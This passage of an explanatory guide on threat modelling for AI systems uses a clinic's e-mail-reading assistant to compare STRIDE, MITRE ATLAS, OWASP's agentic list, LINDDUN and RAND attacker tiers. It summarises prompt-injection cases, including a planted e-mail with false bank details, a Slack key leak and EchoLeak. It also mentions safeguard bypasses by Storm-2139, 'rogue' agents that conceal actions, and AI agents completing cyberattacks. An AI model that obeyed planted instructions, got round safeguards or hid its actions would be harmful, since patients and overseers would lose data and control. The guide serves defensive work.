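| Repudiation | Who could deny having changed a document? | A doctor who corrects a dosing guide after a mistake, using a login that colleagues share |
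| Information disclosure | Who could learn from the assistant what they can't open themselves? | An employee who asks about a colleague's sick note |
| Denial of service | Who could make the store useless? | An angry former patient whose thousands of near-identical complaints crowd out other passages |
| Elevation of privilege | Who could gain the assistant's powers by writing something it will retrieve? | A relative with a helper's login who e-mails an instruction to reveal the patient's notes |

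The clinic's access table already has rows for most of these people, but no separate row for the former patient. The former patient can do no more than any other e-mail sender, so the team adds an entry to the threat model without changing the table. The doctor and the receptionist also need new entries in the threat model, because the earlier staff entries dealt mostly with snooping.

Researchers have shown that attacks through retrieved documents can work. In an August 2024 exercise, the security company Zenity sent an e-mail containing false bank details to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot. When the user searched for a supplier's account before making a payment, Copilot retrieved the e-mail and presented it as a trustworthy source. In another exercise that month, PromptArmor posted an instruction in a public Slack channel and got Slack's assistant to leak a key from a private channel. The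 EchoLeak attack of 2025 needed only an e-mail that the victim didn't have to open.

MITRE's *Gather RAG-Indexed Targets* adds a step that the STRIDE check doesn't cover. Attackers can read public documentation or question the system to learn which sources feed its retrieval store, so a notice on the clinic's website saying that the assistant searches incoming e-mail would help them. MITRE's *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application* describes how a planted instruction can stay in a system for a long time and affect several users and AI tools. The list's entry for e-mail senders should therefore include as victims everyone who might later retrieve the message.

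Some harms from the store fit none of the six categories:

- A leaflet was correct when the clinic added it, but the medical advice has since changed. The assistant still quotes it.
- A patient asks a question in Polish, and the software finds nothing useful among the English leaflets.
- A hospital letter mentions the illness of a patient's sister. A doctor who may read the letter gets it in an answer, so there is no breach, but the sister never agreed to this use.
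- A drug company supplies a leaflet worded to come up whenever anyone asks about back pain, and it favours the company's product. The clinic knows who wrote it and added it willingly.

The drug company is a real gap, because it is in neither the access table nor the list of known attackers. Its method falls under MITRE's *Retrieval Content Crafting*, in which somebody writes content for a search to find, to influence the person searching, with or without a prompt injection. After going through the six categories, a team can catch such cases by also asking what could go wrong if everybody had permission for what they did.

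### ATLAS and the limits of observed attacks

Those techniques come from *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. Its July 2026 release groups techniques under 16 tactics. A tactic is what an attacker is trying to do at one step of an attack, such as steal passwords or avoid detection. Fourteen of the tactics have counterparts in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks. The two specific to AI are gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, for instance by training a copy to practise on.

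Each technique also has a maturity label, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" that it has worked in a test on a realistic system, and "realized" that a threat actor has used it in a real incident. According to Cunningham and Dotter's *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026), users can now filter the catalogue by these labels. The filter helps a team decide which defences to build first. It is poorly suited to shortening a list of actors, because the labels don't show who would have a reason to use a technique at the clinic.

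The case studies are more useful for finding people, because each has a field for the actor. In one real incident, two people fooled a Chinese tax office's face recognition and collected $77 million. In another, a man wore wigs to match forged identity documents and received at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits. A team that pictures only skilled hackers could overlook someone like him. Other real incidents involve users of the message board 4chan, the Russian state-backed group APT28 and three Chinese AI laboratories.

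ATLAS is weaker on victims. Each case study has a "target", which is usually a system or an organisation. In one case, the group Storm-2139 used stolen logins to get around the safeguards on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, and the group's customers made sexual images of celebrities. The target field lists Microsoft's service but not the celebrities. For the man in wigs, it lists the state agency that paid him but not the people whose identities he stole.

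The actor field has gaps too. Of the first 62 case studies, 44 are exercises, in which the actor is whoever ran the test. For example, the entry for the false bank details lists Zenity, but the clinic needs to know who might really do this to it, perhaps a supplier in financial trouble. Of the 18 real incidents, nine list the actor as unknown. As with the AI companies' misuse reports, these proportions probably reflect what people choose to publish.

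New cases can also take time to appear in a catalogue. MITRE dates the Storm-2139 case to December 2024 but added it to ATLAS in June 2026. By contrast, it added a case about exposed control panels for OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers, 12 days after a researcher found them. MITRE (2026) also mapped the wider pattern of attacks on OpenClaw in February of that year. ATLAS had 33 case studies in September 2025 and more than 60 by July 2026, so a team that checked its list against the earlier edition should check again. MITRE now publishes updates every month.

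Even an up-to-date catalogue would contain only what people have already done, and a new feature can give different people a reason to act. If the clinic let its assistant renew prescriptions, people who misuse or resell medicines would have a reason to manipulate it, but the clinic couldn't learn about them from cases involving booking assistants. MITRE's advice on testing, added in July 2026, tells teams to define the adversary's objectives, access, knowledge, capabilities, resources and constraints for their own system, and to use ATLAS for the methods.

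### Lists made for agents

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software risks, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces the ten entries. They are for AI systems that take actions, so the team can turn each one into a question about the clinic.

| OWASP entry | Whom the clinic should look for |
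|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Anyone whose words the assistant reads |
| 2. Tool misuse | Anyone who could make the assistant misuse the booking tool |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | Anyone holding a leaked key or password |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Makers of tools that the assistant loads while running |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | Anyone whose text could reach a program that runs code |
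| 6. Memory and context poisoning | Earlier users whose words the assistant still remembers |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | A patient's own AI agent, or a program posing as one |
| 8. Cascading failures | People served by other systems, such as a hospital that receives a wrong referral |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | The receptionist who approves drafts, and whoever wants to mislead her |
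| 10. Rogue agents | The assistant itself |

The seventh entry exposes a gap. A patient might ask a personal AI agent to book an appointment, and the agent would then write to the clinic's assistant. The access table has a row for the patient, but a web page could have hijacked the agent before it wrote to the assistant, and the clinic would see only a logged-in patient. The eighth entry adds the hospital's patients, who may have no connection with the clinic.

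Sotiropoulos and colleagues attach a named case to six of the entries and insist that the risks are not theoretical. ATLAS describes two of the six cases more cautiously. It classes EchoLeak, the example for goal hijack, as an exercise and records no evidence that anyone used it outside testing. In the example for tool misuse, an intruder altered the add-on for Amazon Q, a coding assistant, so that it would delete users' files. Amazon distributed the altered version, but an error in the code stopped it from working. These two cases are reason enough to keep both entries on a checklist, but they don't show that the harms are common.

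"Rogue agents" needs splitting before it goes into a threat model. OWASP's launch post illustrates it with misalignment, concealment and self-directed action, whereas the *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* from Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, describes "compromised or malicious agents" that act like insiders. If an outsider has taken over the agent, the clinic can remove the outsider's access, but if nobody has, the clinic needs a different plan. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, *Turning the OWASP Agentic Top 10 into Operational AI Security*, adds that in many of the most damaging cases an agent does something it was technically allowed to do, which is another reason to follow any check with the question about permission.

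MAESTRO, which the Cloud Security Alliance published in 2025, divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. The team looks for threats within each layer and for threats that spread from one layer to another. To find people to add to the list, the team can ask who supplies, runs or can change each layer.

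At the clinic, MAESTRO's evaluation and observability layer is the most likely to add someone to the list. If the IT contractor sends the assistant's logs to an outside monitoring service, that company can read what patients write and could hide signs of an attack. People are unlikely to think of the company as part of the assistant. MAESTRO is less helpful for finding someone like the patient's sister, who doesn't supply or run any part of the system.

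### Who makes the model and who rents it

Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) sorts 15 risks by the part of an AI system in which they arise. Batzolis and colleagues, who compare SAIF with 11 other frameworks, note that version 2.0 added concerns about agents. They also note that SAIF separates the model creator from the model consumer, roles that correspond roughly to the developer and the deployer. The clinic is therefore the consumer, although the word may make readers think of patients.

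The split between creator and consumer is most useful for deciding who is responsible for each risk. The team writes "creator", "consumer" or "both" beside each risk, depending on who could reduce it. For risks marked "creator", the clinic has to ask the AI company what it does about them, because the clinic can't fix them itself. If the clinic began to fine-tune its own model, it would be both a creator and a consumer.

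Two roles are too few for an actor list. Patients fit neither role, and annotators, the cloud host and the booking-tool maker are hard to place. The creator also counts as a defender in this split, so a team that relied on it could easily leave out the AI company that trains on more chats than it agreed to.

Batzolis and colleagues point out that neither SAIF nor ATLAS covers decommissioning. A clinic that used only these two would get no reminder of the contractor whose key still works after the assistant is shut down.

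### LINDDUN and privacy

LINDDUN takes its name from seven kinds of privacy threat, which Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues (2026), in *PriMod4AI*, use as the basis for an automated tool. At the clinic they might look like this:

- **Linking:** somebody connects a patient's chat questions with the times of her bookings.
- **Identifying:** somebody works out who wrote a chat after the clinic has removed the name.
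- **Non-repudiation:** a patient can't plausibly deny having asked about an HIV test.
- **Detecting:** the assistant replies "you may not open that file", which reveals that the file exists.
- **Data disclosure:** the clinic collects, keeps or shares more than it needs.
- **Unawareness:** people don't know what happens to their data or have no say in it.
- **Non-compliance:** the clinic breaks the law or its own policy.

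Several of these threats can arise without an intruder. The clinic itself can cause the last three through ordinary work, which makes LINDDUN the best of these frameworks for prompting an organisation to list itself. Its unawareness category also covers the sister in the hospital letter.

Non-repudiation, a threat in LINDDUN, is the reverse of repudiation in STRIDE. The usual remedy for repudiation is a detailed log, but that log can harm the patient, because a controlling partner or an employer who obtained it would have proof of what she asked. The clinic needs both entries in its list. It could keep the log but limit who can open it and for how long.

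Savaliya and colleagues point out that LINDDUN doesn't cover privacy attacks on the model itself. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a person's data was in the training set. In model inversion, the attacker reconstructs private details from what the model produces. Microsoft's 2019 guidance describes both, but calls membership inference "a privacy issue, not a security issue" and leaves the response to privacy staff. If those staff use plain LINDDUN, both teams could fail to address membership inference.

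This matters at the clinic because the AI company trains later versions of its model on some of the chats. Anyone who can query a later version, including customers of unrelated businesses, might recover something a patient wrote and therefore belongs on the list.

### Language models as threat modellers

A team could also ask a language model to run these checks. Two studies tested models on related work.

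For the master's thesis *Assessing the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Automated Threat Modeling*, Batista (2025) broke down a real application, SUNDIAL, into its components and wrote a STRIDE threat model for it by hand. Three language models then produced their own threat models with a tool called STRIDE GPT, using four kinds of prompt. Another language model compared these with the handmade one and scored them from 1 to 5 on consistency, plausibility, and coverage of targets, weaknesses and attack types.

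No combination of model and prompt came consistently close to the reference in all six categories. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the oldest model mentioned, had trouble with the wider context and gave less detail than Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5. The prompt that did best in most categories guided the model through steps and showed it generic threats to avoid, so that its answers would be specific to the application. A similar prompt is worth using to ask a model for an actor list.

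PriMod4AI deals with privacy. Savaliya and colleagues built two collections of reference material, one on LINDDUN and one on attacks against models, drawn from about 30 sources. For each data flow, their software retrieves the seven most relevant passages and asks a language model to list the threats. They tested it with two language models on a face authentication system with 7 data flows and a self-driving system with 14.

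They had no expert list of the correct threats, so they compared the results with those of PILLAR, an existing tool that also uses a language model to apply LINDDUN. A human analyst first removed irrelevant threats from PILLAR's output.

| System | Model | Share of PILLAR's findings repeated | Average share of the seven categories found per data flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face authentication | GPT-OSS | 85.0% | 82.1% |
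| Face authentication | Llama 3.1 | 77.5% | 73.2% |
| Self-driving | GPT-OSS | 85.2% | 81.1% |
| Self-driving | Llama 3.1 | 80.2% | 71.3% |

A "finding" is a category that PILLAR flagged for a particular data flow. A score of 85% means that the two tools often agreed about where a kind of threat arises. Both could have missed the same threat, and flagging more categories isn't always better, since some may not apply.

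Savaliya and colleagues also measured how often their two models agreed on whether a threat was present. The models agreed 78.2% of the time for face authentication and 71.5% for self-driving. One of the study's measures rescales agreement so that 50% counts as zero and 100% as one, which makes the self-driving figure a modest 0.43. Even that may be too high, because the software treated two threats as the same when their names were only loosely similar.

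Neither study measured whether any actors were missing. Batista's scores cover what an attacker could target and how, but not who the attacker might be. PriMod4AI's output has fields for a threat's name, justification, category, lifecycle stage and source, but none for a person. In its example, biometric data "may be exposed" if the system sends it unencrypted, with no mention of who could obtain it. The trials with human teams also counted threats, so they didn't measure missing actors either.

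Both studies used models that are well behind those available in December 2026, so newer ones may do better. A team can run its own small test by removing five people from a finished list, giving a model the system description and seeing how many it restores. The team should leave out confidential details unless it trusts the model's provider, because an attacker could use a threat model to find weak points. Batista reviewed the information about SUNDIAL for this reason before giving it to any model.

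### Choosing two frameworks

| Framework | What it lists | What changed for AI | Actors it helps to find | Actors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE and its AI versions | Six kinds of threat, or seven in ASTRIDE | Training data, models and agents come into scope | Data suppliers, partners, staff | People harmed when everybody had permission |
| ATLAS | Methods and past cases | Two new tactics; many new techniques | Fraudsters, trolls, states, rival laboratories | Attackers nobody has identified; victims |
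| OWASP agentic list | Ten risks | Written for agents | Toolmakers, other agents, staff who approve actions | People mentioned in the data |
| MAESTRO | Seven layers | Written for agents | Suppliers of each layer | People who run no part of the system |
| SAIF | 15 risks | Written for AI; agents added in 2.0 | The model's creator and consumer, as defenders | Annotators, patients, former contractors |
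| LINDDUN | Seven privacy threats | Extensions such as PriMod4AI add attacks on models | People in the data; the organisation itself | Attackers who want something other than data |

For a deployer such as the clinic, OWASP's agentic list and LINDDUN make the best pair. OWASP's list covers people who might steer, supply or impersonate an agent, and LINDDUN covers people who can be harmed even when the agent works normally. Together they have 17 items, few enough to go through in an afternoon. Pairing OWASP's list with ATLAS would add fewer people to the threat model, because both concentrate on attacks and share some cases.

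A developer that trains its own models should use ATLAS instead of OWASP's list. It also has to consider stolen weights and poisoned data, and it probably has the staff to work through a much longer catalogue. It should still keep LINDDUN, and add membership inference and model inversion by hand.

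## Deciding how capable each attacker is assumed to be

Suppose the clinic's IT contractor spends an afternoon e-mailing hidden instructions to the assistant, and none of them works. The clinic now has some evidence about strangers who try for an afternoon, but very little about a gang that can keep trying for months. The entry "e-mail senders" covers both, so it also needs an attacker profile, which is a stated set of assumptions about an attacker's skill, knowledge, people, equipment, money and time.

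### RAND's five tiers

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024), a report on preventing the theft of weights, defines the best-known scale, which has five tiers of "operational capacity" (OC).

| Tier | People | Time | Budget | What they already have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
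| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal equipment for attacks |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and a state's help, such as legal cover |
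| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, some years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The tiers are cumulative, so an OC4 operation can do everything an OC3 operation can. They describe operations rather than groups, so a skilled hacker who sends the same crude attack to thousands of targets is running an OC1 operation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the tiers to actors by treating an "OC3 actor" as one whose operations reach OC3 at most. A defender should still ask how much a group would spend on this particular target, which may be far less than it could.

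The assumed tier determines which defences a developer needs. RAND asked experts to rate, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), how feasible 38 kinds of attack would be for each tier against an average technology company with only basic security. Bribing staff scored 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3. RAND generally places a defence at the lowest security level where the matching attack scores above 1, so protection against bribery begins at the third of its five levels. Protection against attacks on out-of-date software begins at the first level, because those attacks scored 3 even for the amateurs in OC1. A developer that assumes OC2 instead of OC3 could therefore leave out defences against bribery.

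OC3 awkwardly groups insiders with criminal gangs. An engineer like Linwei Ding would belong there because of his job, while a gang belongs there because of its staff and money. RAND grouped them because a strong defence against either costs about the same, but it acknowledges that the measures overlap only partly, so a threat model needs a separate entry for each.

RAND acknowledges that combining funding, expertise, staff, access and infrastructure into one scale is a simplification. It tells readers to find the tier that fits best and then adjust for the differences. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about the two highest tiers, where many operations never become public. Budgets can also be a poor guide to capability in those tiers, because a state that already owns the tools spends little extra to reuse them.

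RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reuses the tiers unchanged for a different asset, the techniques and know-how that someone can pass on in a short conversation. Its experts rated several routes to stealing them as feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees. These attacks depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

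Stealing something and using it can require different abilities. A thief with a stolen training method still needs computing power, data and engineers to use it, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the thief could sell it to somebody who has them. A team should therefore rate the capabilities of the thief and the eventual user separately.

The clinic can use RAND's definitions but not its scores. The clinic has no weights to steal, and RAND left out most prompt injection and training-data poisoning because they rarely help anyone steal weights.

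### Six attributes instead of one scale

In his master's capstone at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, James Zhang (2026) rates each attribute of an attacker separately. His taxonomy covers two risks, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. He designed it mainly for developers of downloadable models, who can't withdraw a model after releasing it.

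Five of the six attributes have five tiers and one has four, for a total of 29 tiers. An attacker profile takes one tier from each attribute, so there are 5⁵ × 4 = 12,500 possible profiles. Many would be strange, such as a lone attacker with under $1,000 and a large secure laboratory. A team that is unsure which tier applies can give a range.

One of Zhang's two worked examples is a small criminal group that wants money. The table compares the tiers he assigns to the group with his description of it.

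| Attribute | Tiers, from lowest to highest | Tier assigned | Description in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI models) | Basic, intermediate, advanced, expert, pioneer | Advanced | Intermediate fluency with AI systems |
| Prior domain knowledge | Uninformed, aware, educated, skilled, authoritative | Aware | Limited knowledge of the target |
| Organisational capacity | Siloed, group, specialised, structured, institutional | Group | Five people with informal leadership |
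| Operational infrastructure | General, privileged, dedicated, extensive | Dedicated | Rented infrastructure and attack tools that are on sale |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000; to $50,000; to $1 million; to $10 million; above | $50,000 to $1 million | Moderate resources |
| Time horizon | Under a day; to a week; to a month; to six months; longer | A day to a week | Wants a quick pay-off |

This group would be hard to place on RAND's scale because its budget fits OC3, its time fits OC1, and its five members fall between OC2 and OC3. Rating each attribute separately preserves those differences, which matter to a defender. For example, a delay that wouldn't stop a patient group may stop one that gives up after a week.

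However, two of the assigned tiers don't match the description. In Zhang's definitions, an intermediate attacker can run and control their own copy of a model, while an advanced one builds automated systems around models. The group's "intermediate" fluency should therefore put it one tier lower. Attackers own and control "dedicated" infrastructure, whereas the owner of rented servers can cut them off. Zhang puts commercially available computing power in the lowest tier, "general", so the group's rented infrastructure probably belongs one or two tiers lower.

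His other example has a similar problem. The profile lists a lone graduate researcher as "intermediate", but the researcher has little experience with AI beyond consumer chat services, which fits "basic".

These may be slips, but they would change a test. Testers would get custom-built software and their own machines based on the assigned tiers, but a model they run themselves and some rented servers based on the description. If the person who wrote the definitions can apply them inconsistently, other people probably will too. Zhang checked his taxonomy against published criteria for a good classification, but didn't test whether different people would score the same attacker alike. A team using it should have two people score each attacker separately, write down a reason for every tier, and then discuss their differences.

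The evidence behind the tiers is also uneven, and Zhang treats it as a rough guide. He based the money tiers partly on a study of 40 terrorist plots in western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. For time, he used records of how long terrorists spent planning attacks, and figures from the security company Mandiant on how long intruders stay in a network before anyone detects them. The median in 2025 was 14 days. That number depends on the defenders' alertness as well as the attackers' patience, and it leaves out the time attackers spend preparing.

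### What AI companies assume

Many large AI developers publish a safety policy that sets out which model abilities would trigger extra safeguards. Zhang collected every description of an attacker in the policies of the 12 developers that had published one by 21 April 2026. These are the descriptions for cyberattacks:

| Developer | Attacker described |
|---|---|
| Magic | A talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power |
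| Amazon | A "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of cyberattacks |
| Microsoft | Several, from "low-skilled" to "well-resourced and expert" |
| OpenAI | "Unilateral actors" and "professional hackers" |
| Google DeepMind | "Well-resourced state actors" |
| G42 | A "determined actor" who can write prompts, fine-tune models and use agents |
| Meta | Only a comparison with expert teams that would need a month or more |
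| Anthropic | None, though it describes several for weapons |
| Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia, xAI | None, for cyberattacks or for weapons |

Magic's description is the easiest to turn into a test because it specifies a level of education, a time limit and a budget. "Well-resourced" could mean $1 million or $1 billion. The four companies in the last row may have more precise assumptions in internal documents, but outsiders can't check a test against those.

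Google DeepMind's policy is the only one in the survey whose quoted wording refers to a RAND tier. The company reasons that the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons have low to medium resources, and so are unlikely to pose an OC3-level threat to the model's weights. This is plausible if those people have to steal the weights themselves, but less reassuring if a stronger group could steal the weights and publish or sell them.

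Several of these companies also say they want their tests to be realistic. OpenAI, for example, aims to match the high end of what attackers could get out of a model. Zhang objects that nobody can judge whether a test is realistic without knowing which attacker it should resemble. He also notes that major developers of downloadable models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly published no descriptions of attackers.

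The survey describes the policies as of a single date. Anthropic's and Meta's versions were less than three weeks old at the time, so anyone relying on a company's wording should look up its current policy.

### Turning a profile into a test

Each attribute settles part of a test's design. If a developer wanted to know what Zhang's criminal group could do with a new model, and used his description instead of the assigned tiers, the test might look like this:

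| What the profile assumes | What the test allows |
|---|---|
| Intermediate skill with AI | Testers run their own copy of a downloadable model, or try to get past a hosted model's safeguards; they don't retrain either |
| Limited knowledge of the target | Participants have general computing skills and receive no inside information |
| Five people | Testers divide the work and share notes over several sessions |
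| Rented infrastructure | Rented servers and attack tools that anyone can buy |
| $50,000 to $1 million | Thousands of attempts, with generous limits on each |
| Up to a week | Several days, plus time to learn how the test environment works |

The more the assumed attacker knows, the more help testers should get at the start. Zhang suggests giving them the results of steps the real attacker could already do, so that the model doesn't fail at a step the attacker wouldn't need it for. This can change the result considerably. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on realistic practice networks, agents generally did better with more information about the task, but a hint that named only the type of weakness often wasn't enough for a working attack.

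The number of attempts matters just as much, because even a model with a low success rate is likely to succeed eventually if it gets enough tries, as with planted instructions. Two companies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model if one tests it more times than the other. If the model succeeds in 5% of attempts, a company that tests it five times has about a 23% chance of seeing at least one success, while one that tests it 100 times has a chance of over 99%.

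The UK AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which each attempt could use up to 50 million tokens and cost about $10 on average. At that price, RAND's amateur attacker, who has $1,000, could afford 100 attempts. If 5% of attempts succeeded, each success would cost $200 on average.

The token limit on each attempt also affects the result. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same amount to the success rate, and AISI found that the latest models scored higher still with more than 100 million. A test with too low a limit may therefore underestimate what an attacker with a larger budget could do. Very long attempts can also waste money, because a model may continue after a mistake that has made success impossible. The security company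 Irregular, which worked with AISI, suggests calculating the cost per success at several limits to find the lowest.

These results are for cyber tasks and may not apply elsewhere. For example, an e-mail sender might need many short attempts instead of one long one to fool the clinic's assistant.

Zhang recommends writing the profile before the test and filing it in a public register, as economists do with plans for their experiments. This would stop a company from deciding after a bad result that the test had assumed too strong an attacker.

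### When AI raises the attacker's tier

AI can give an attacker abilities that the profile assumed they lacked. Researchers call this "uplift", which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines as a change in what people can do that results from access to AI. Two 2026 RAND studies suggest how quickly uplift can grow.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that ended in January 2026. The 157 participants tried to complete three simulated multi-step attacks, and half of them could use AI models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical skills. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without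 AI.

Most of the differences were not statistically significant, so the trial is weak evidence that AI helps novices more. It does show why the choice of participants matters, since a company that tested only technical people would have measured the 5-point difference and might have missed the 18-point one.

RAND then gave the same challenges to AI agents. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues used Claude Code, a program that lets Claude models run commands on a computer, with two models available in April 2026. The agents solved every challenge, each in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a program got stuck.

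On these challenges, then, somebody who could install Claude Code could do more than the technical participants could with their chatbots. The comparison is limited because the researchers ran the agents themselves instead of recruiting new novices, and because nobody was defending the target systems. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that future tests need active defenders.

AISI found that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them, although the practice networks used in the test were easier targets than real ones. A small clinic may well have a network like that, so it should no longer assume that an intruder with a stolen password also needs to be a skilled hacker.

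A team shouldn't move every attacker up one tier, though. AI can give an attacker knowledge, speed and some of the work of extra staff, but not a receptionist's login or a state's legal protection. Murray and colleagues estimated how AI affects the risk from nine kinds of cyberattack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The estimated risk rose in seven, and they found no consistent pattern of AI helping weaker or stronger attackers more. They used models from 2025 and advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

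A team is less likely to count AI help twice if it records the attacker's own abilities separately from the AI help it assumes. Otherwise, it might promote a novice to "skilled" because of AI and then give that "skilled" attacker an AI agent in the test. Zhang keeps the two separate by defining prior knowledge to exclude whatever a model could provide.

The assumption about how much AI helps an attacker also needs a date, because models are quickly getting better at cyber tasks. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. Its next estimate was about half that time, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than the new trend predicted.

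### Whether everyone should use the same tiers

A common scale for attacker capability could push organisations towards a single threat model, even though a clinic, an army and a model developer face different attackers. A clinic that copied a developer's attacker profiles might prepare for spies and overlook a relative trying to read a patient's bookings.

Zhang replies that organisations can share a vocabulary without agreeing on whom to fear. Two companies may both report that their models give "low-skilled" attackers little help, even though one tested schoolchildren and the other science graduates. If both had to state the tiers, readers would see the disagreement. As a warning, he cites finance, where six agencies rate companies on their environmental and social conduct. The correlations between their ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, partly because the agencies measured different things.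 Researchers later had to build a common classification to compare the ratings.

The reply is convincing for tests that companies want to compare, but anyone who uses a shared scale still adopts its view of what makes an attacker dangerous. Zhang's attributes measure resources and skill, so a controlling partner who knows his victim's password might score in the lowest tier for money, organisation and skill with AI. Zhang himself warns against judging an attacker by any single attribute, but this man is dangerous because he lives with the victim, which even all six attributes together would miss. RAND's scale has a similar gap except at OC3, which allows for insiders.

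The clinic should therefore keep the access table beside any scale it uses, but it doesn't need 12,500 profiles. For strangers who e-mail the assistant, it could write: "One person with no login, a week to spare, less than $1,000, attack text copied from the internet, and an AI agent available in December 2026." The IT contractor's afternoon of failed e-mails wouldn't be a fair test of the assistant against that attacker. A better test would have an agent write and vary hundreds of e-mails over several days and send them to a copy of the assistant with invented patient records.

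## Deciding whom to leave out, and recording it

The clinic's access table has 15 rows, and the later checks added others, such as the drug company with its leaflet and the outside company that monitors the logs. A small clinic can't build a separate defence for each. Leaving a party out of the threat model means the team adds no defence aimed at that party and accepts any harm from it that the other defences don't prevent. The party's row stays in the access table so the team can find it again when something changes.

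### Wide and narrow guarantees

A defence that works against everyone in a large group also works against any smaller group inside it. For example, a defence that stops everyone who can e-mail the clinic also stops senders who only copy attack text from the internet. The reverse isn't true, because a filter that recognises copied attack text may not stop a patient's nephew who writes his own.

The clinic could protect its records from all e-mail senders by not letting the assistant open any records while it reads e-mail, but then the assistant could no longer answer a patient who e-mails to ask when her appointment is. The filter takes less away from honest patients, and the team can test it by sending it every known attack text and counting how many get through. The team can't test protection against all senders this way, because nobody can list every e-mail that a stranger might write.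 Instead, the team has to reason from the design, in which an account with no access to records can't leak them, and check that the IT contractor set up the account correctly.

This reasoning works only if the smaller group is inside the larger one. A clinic that defends itself against a foreign intelligence service might still have no protection against a patient's husband, who can pick up her unlocked phone.

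### When parties work together

Mead's list of adversaries for voting machines ended with any combination of those adversaries. That is correct in principle, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Fifteen parties make 15 × 14 ÷ 2 = 105 pairs. Since each party is either in a group or not, there are 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 possible groups, counting the 15 parties on their own, and a sixteenth party would roughly double that number. If the team spent five minutes on each, the pairs would take almost nine hours and all the groups more than a year of full-time work.

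Most of these groups can do little that one member couldn't do alone. The IT contractor can already change the assistant's permissions and gains hardly any access from a receptionist's help. It is quicker to list the defences that depend on two people not cooperating, and to ask what happens if they do. The clinic has two such defences, which leaves two pairs to consider instead of 105. A second person approves unusual messages, and a second person reviews the manager's own searches. If the receptionist and the usual approver are a couple, the clinic can choose somebody else to approve her messages.

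The team should also check whether one person has two kinds of access. In a small town, the receptionist is probably also a patient at the clinic, and a nurse may have a login as her mother's helper. Either of them could combine the access listed in two rows without needing an accomplice.

### The argument over realistic attackers

Machine-learning researchers have argued for years about which attackers are worth defending against. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues criticised a large body of work on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model go wrong. Many of the papers tried to protect models against small changes to an input, often ones a person wouldn't notice. Gilmer and colleagues called this work "toy games" with no connection to a specific security problem.

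Their examples show that a narrow guarantee can offer little protection. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past software that recognises the broadcast. His viewers are on his side and don't mind if he crops the picture or films a television screen. A defence against invisible changes wouldn't stop him, because he has no reason to keep his changes invisible.

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they are free to submit, from an undetectable change to a given picture up to any input at all. They argued that anyone who studies one of these categories for security reasons should give at least one convincing example of a real situation that fits it. They still wanted researchers to consider future threats, but to favour realistic situations. A clinic can apply the same test by asking who would do each thing on its list and why.

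Apruzzese and colleagues (2022) summed up a similar complaint as "real attackers don't compute gradients". A gradient shows an attacker which small changes to an input will change the model's answer most. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues, working with people from industry, could not find a real attacker who had used one.

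Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI what outsiders could reach in their systems. They compared the answers with the assumptions in published research on six kinds of attack.

| Attack | What researchers assumed | What practitioners reported |
|---|---|---|
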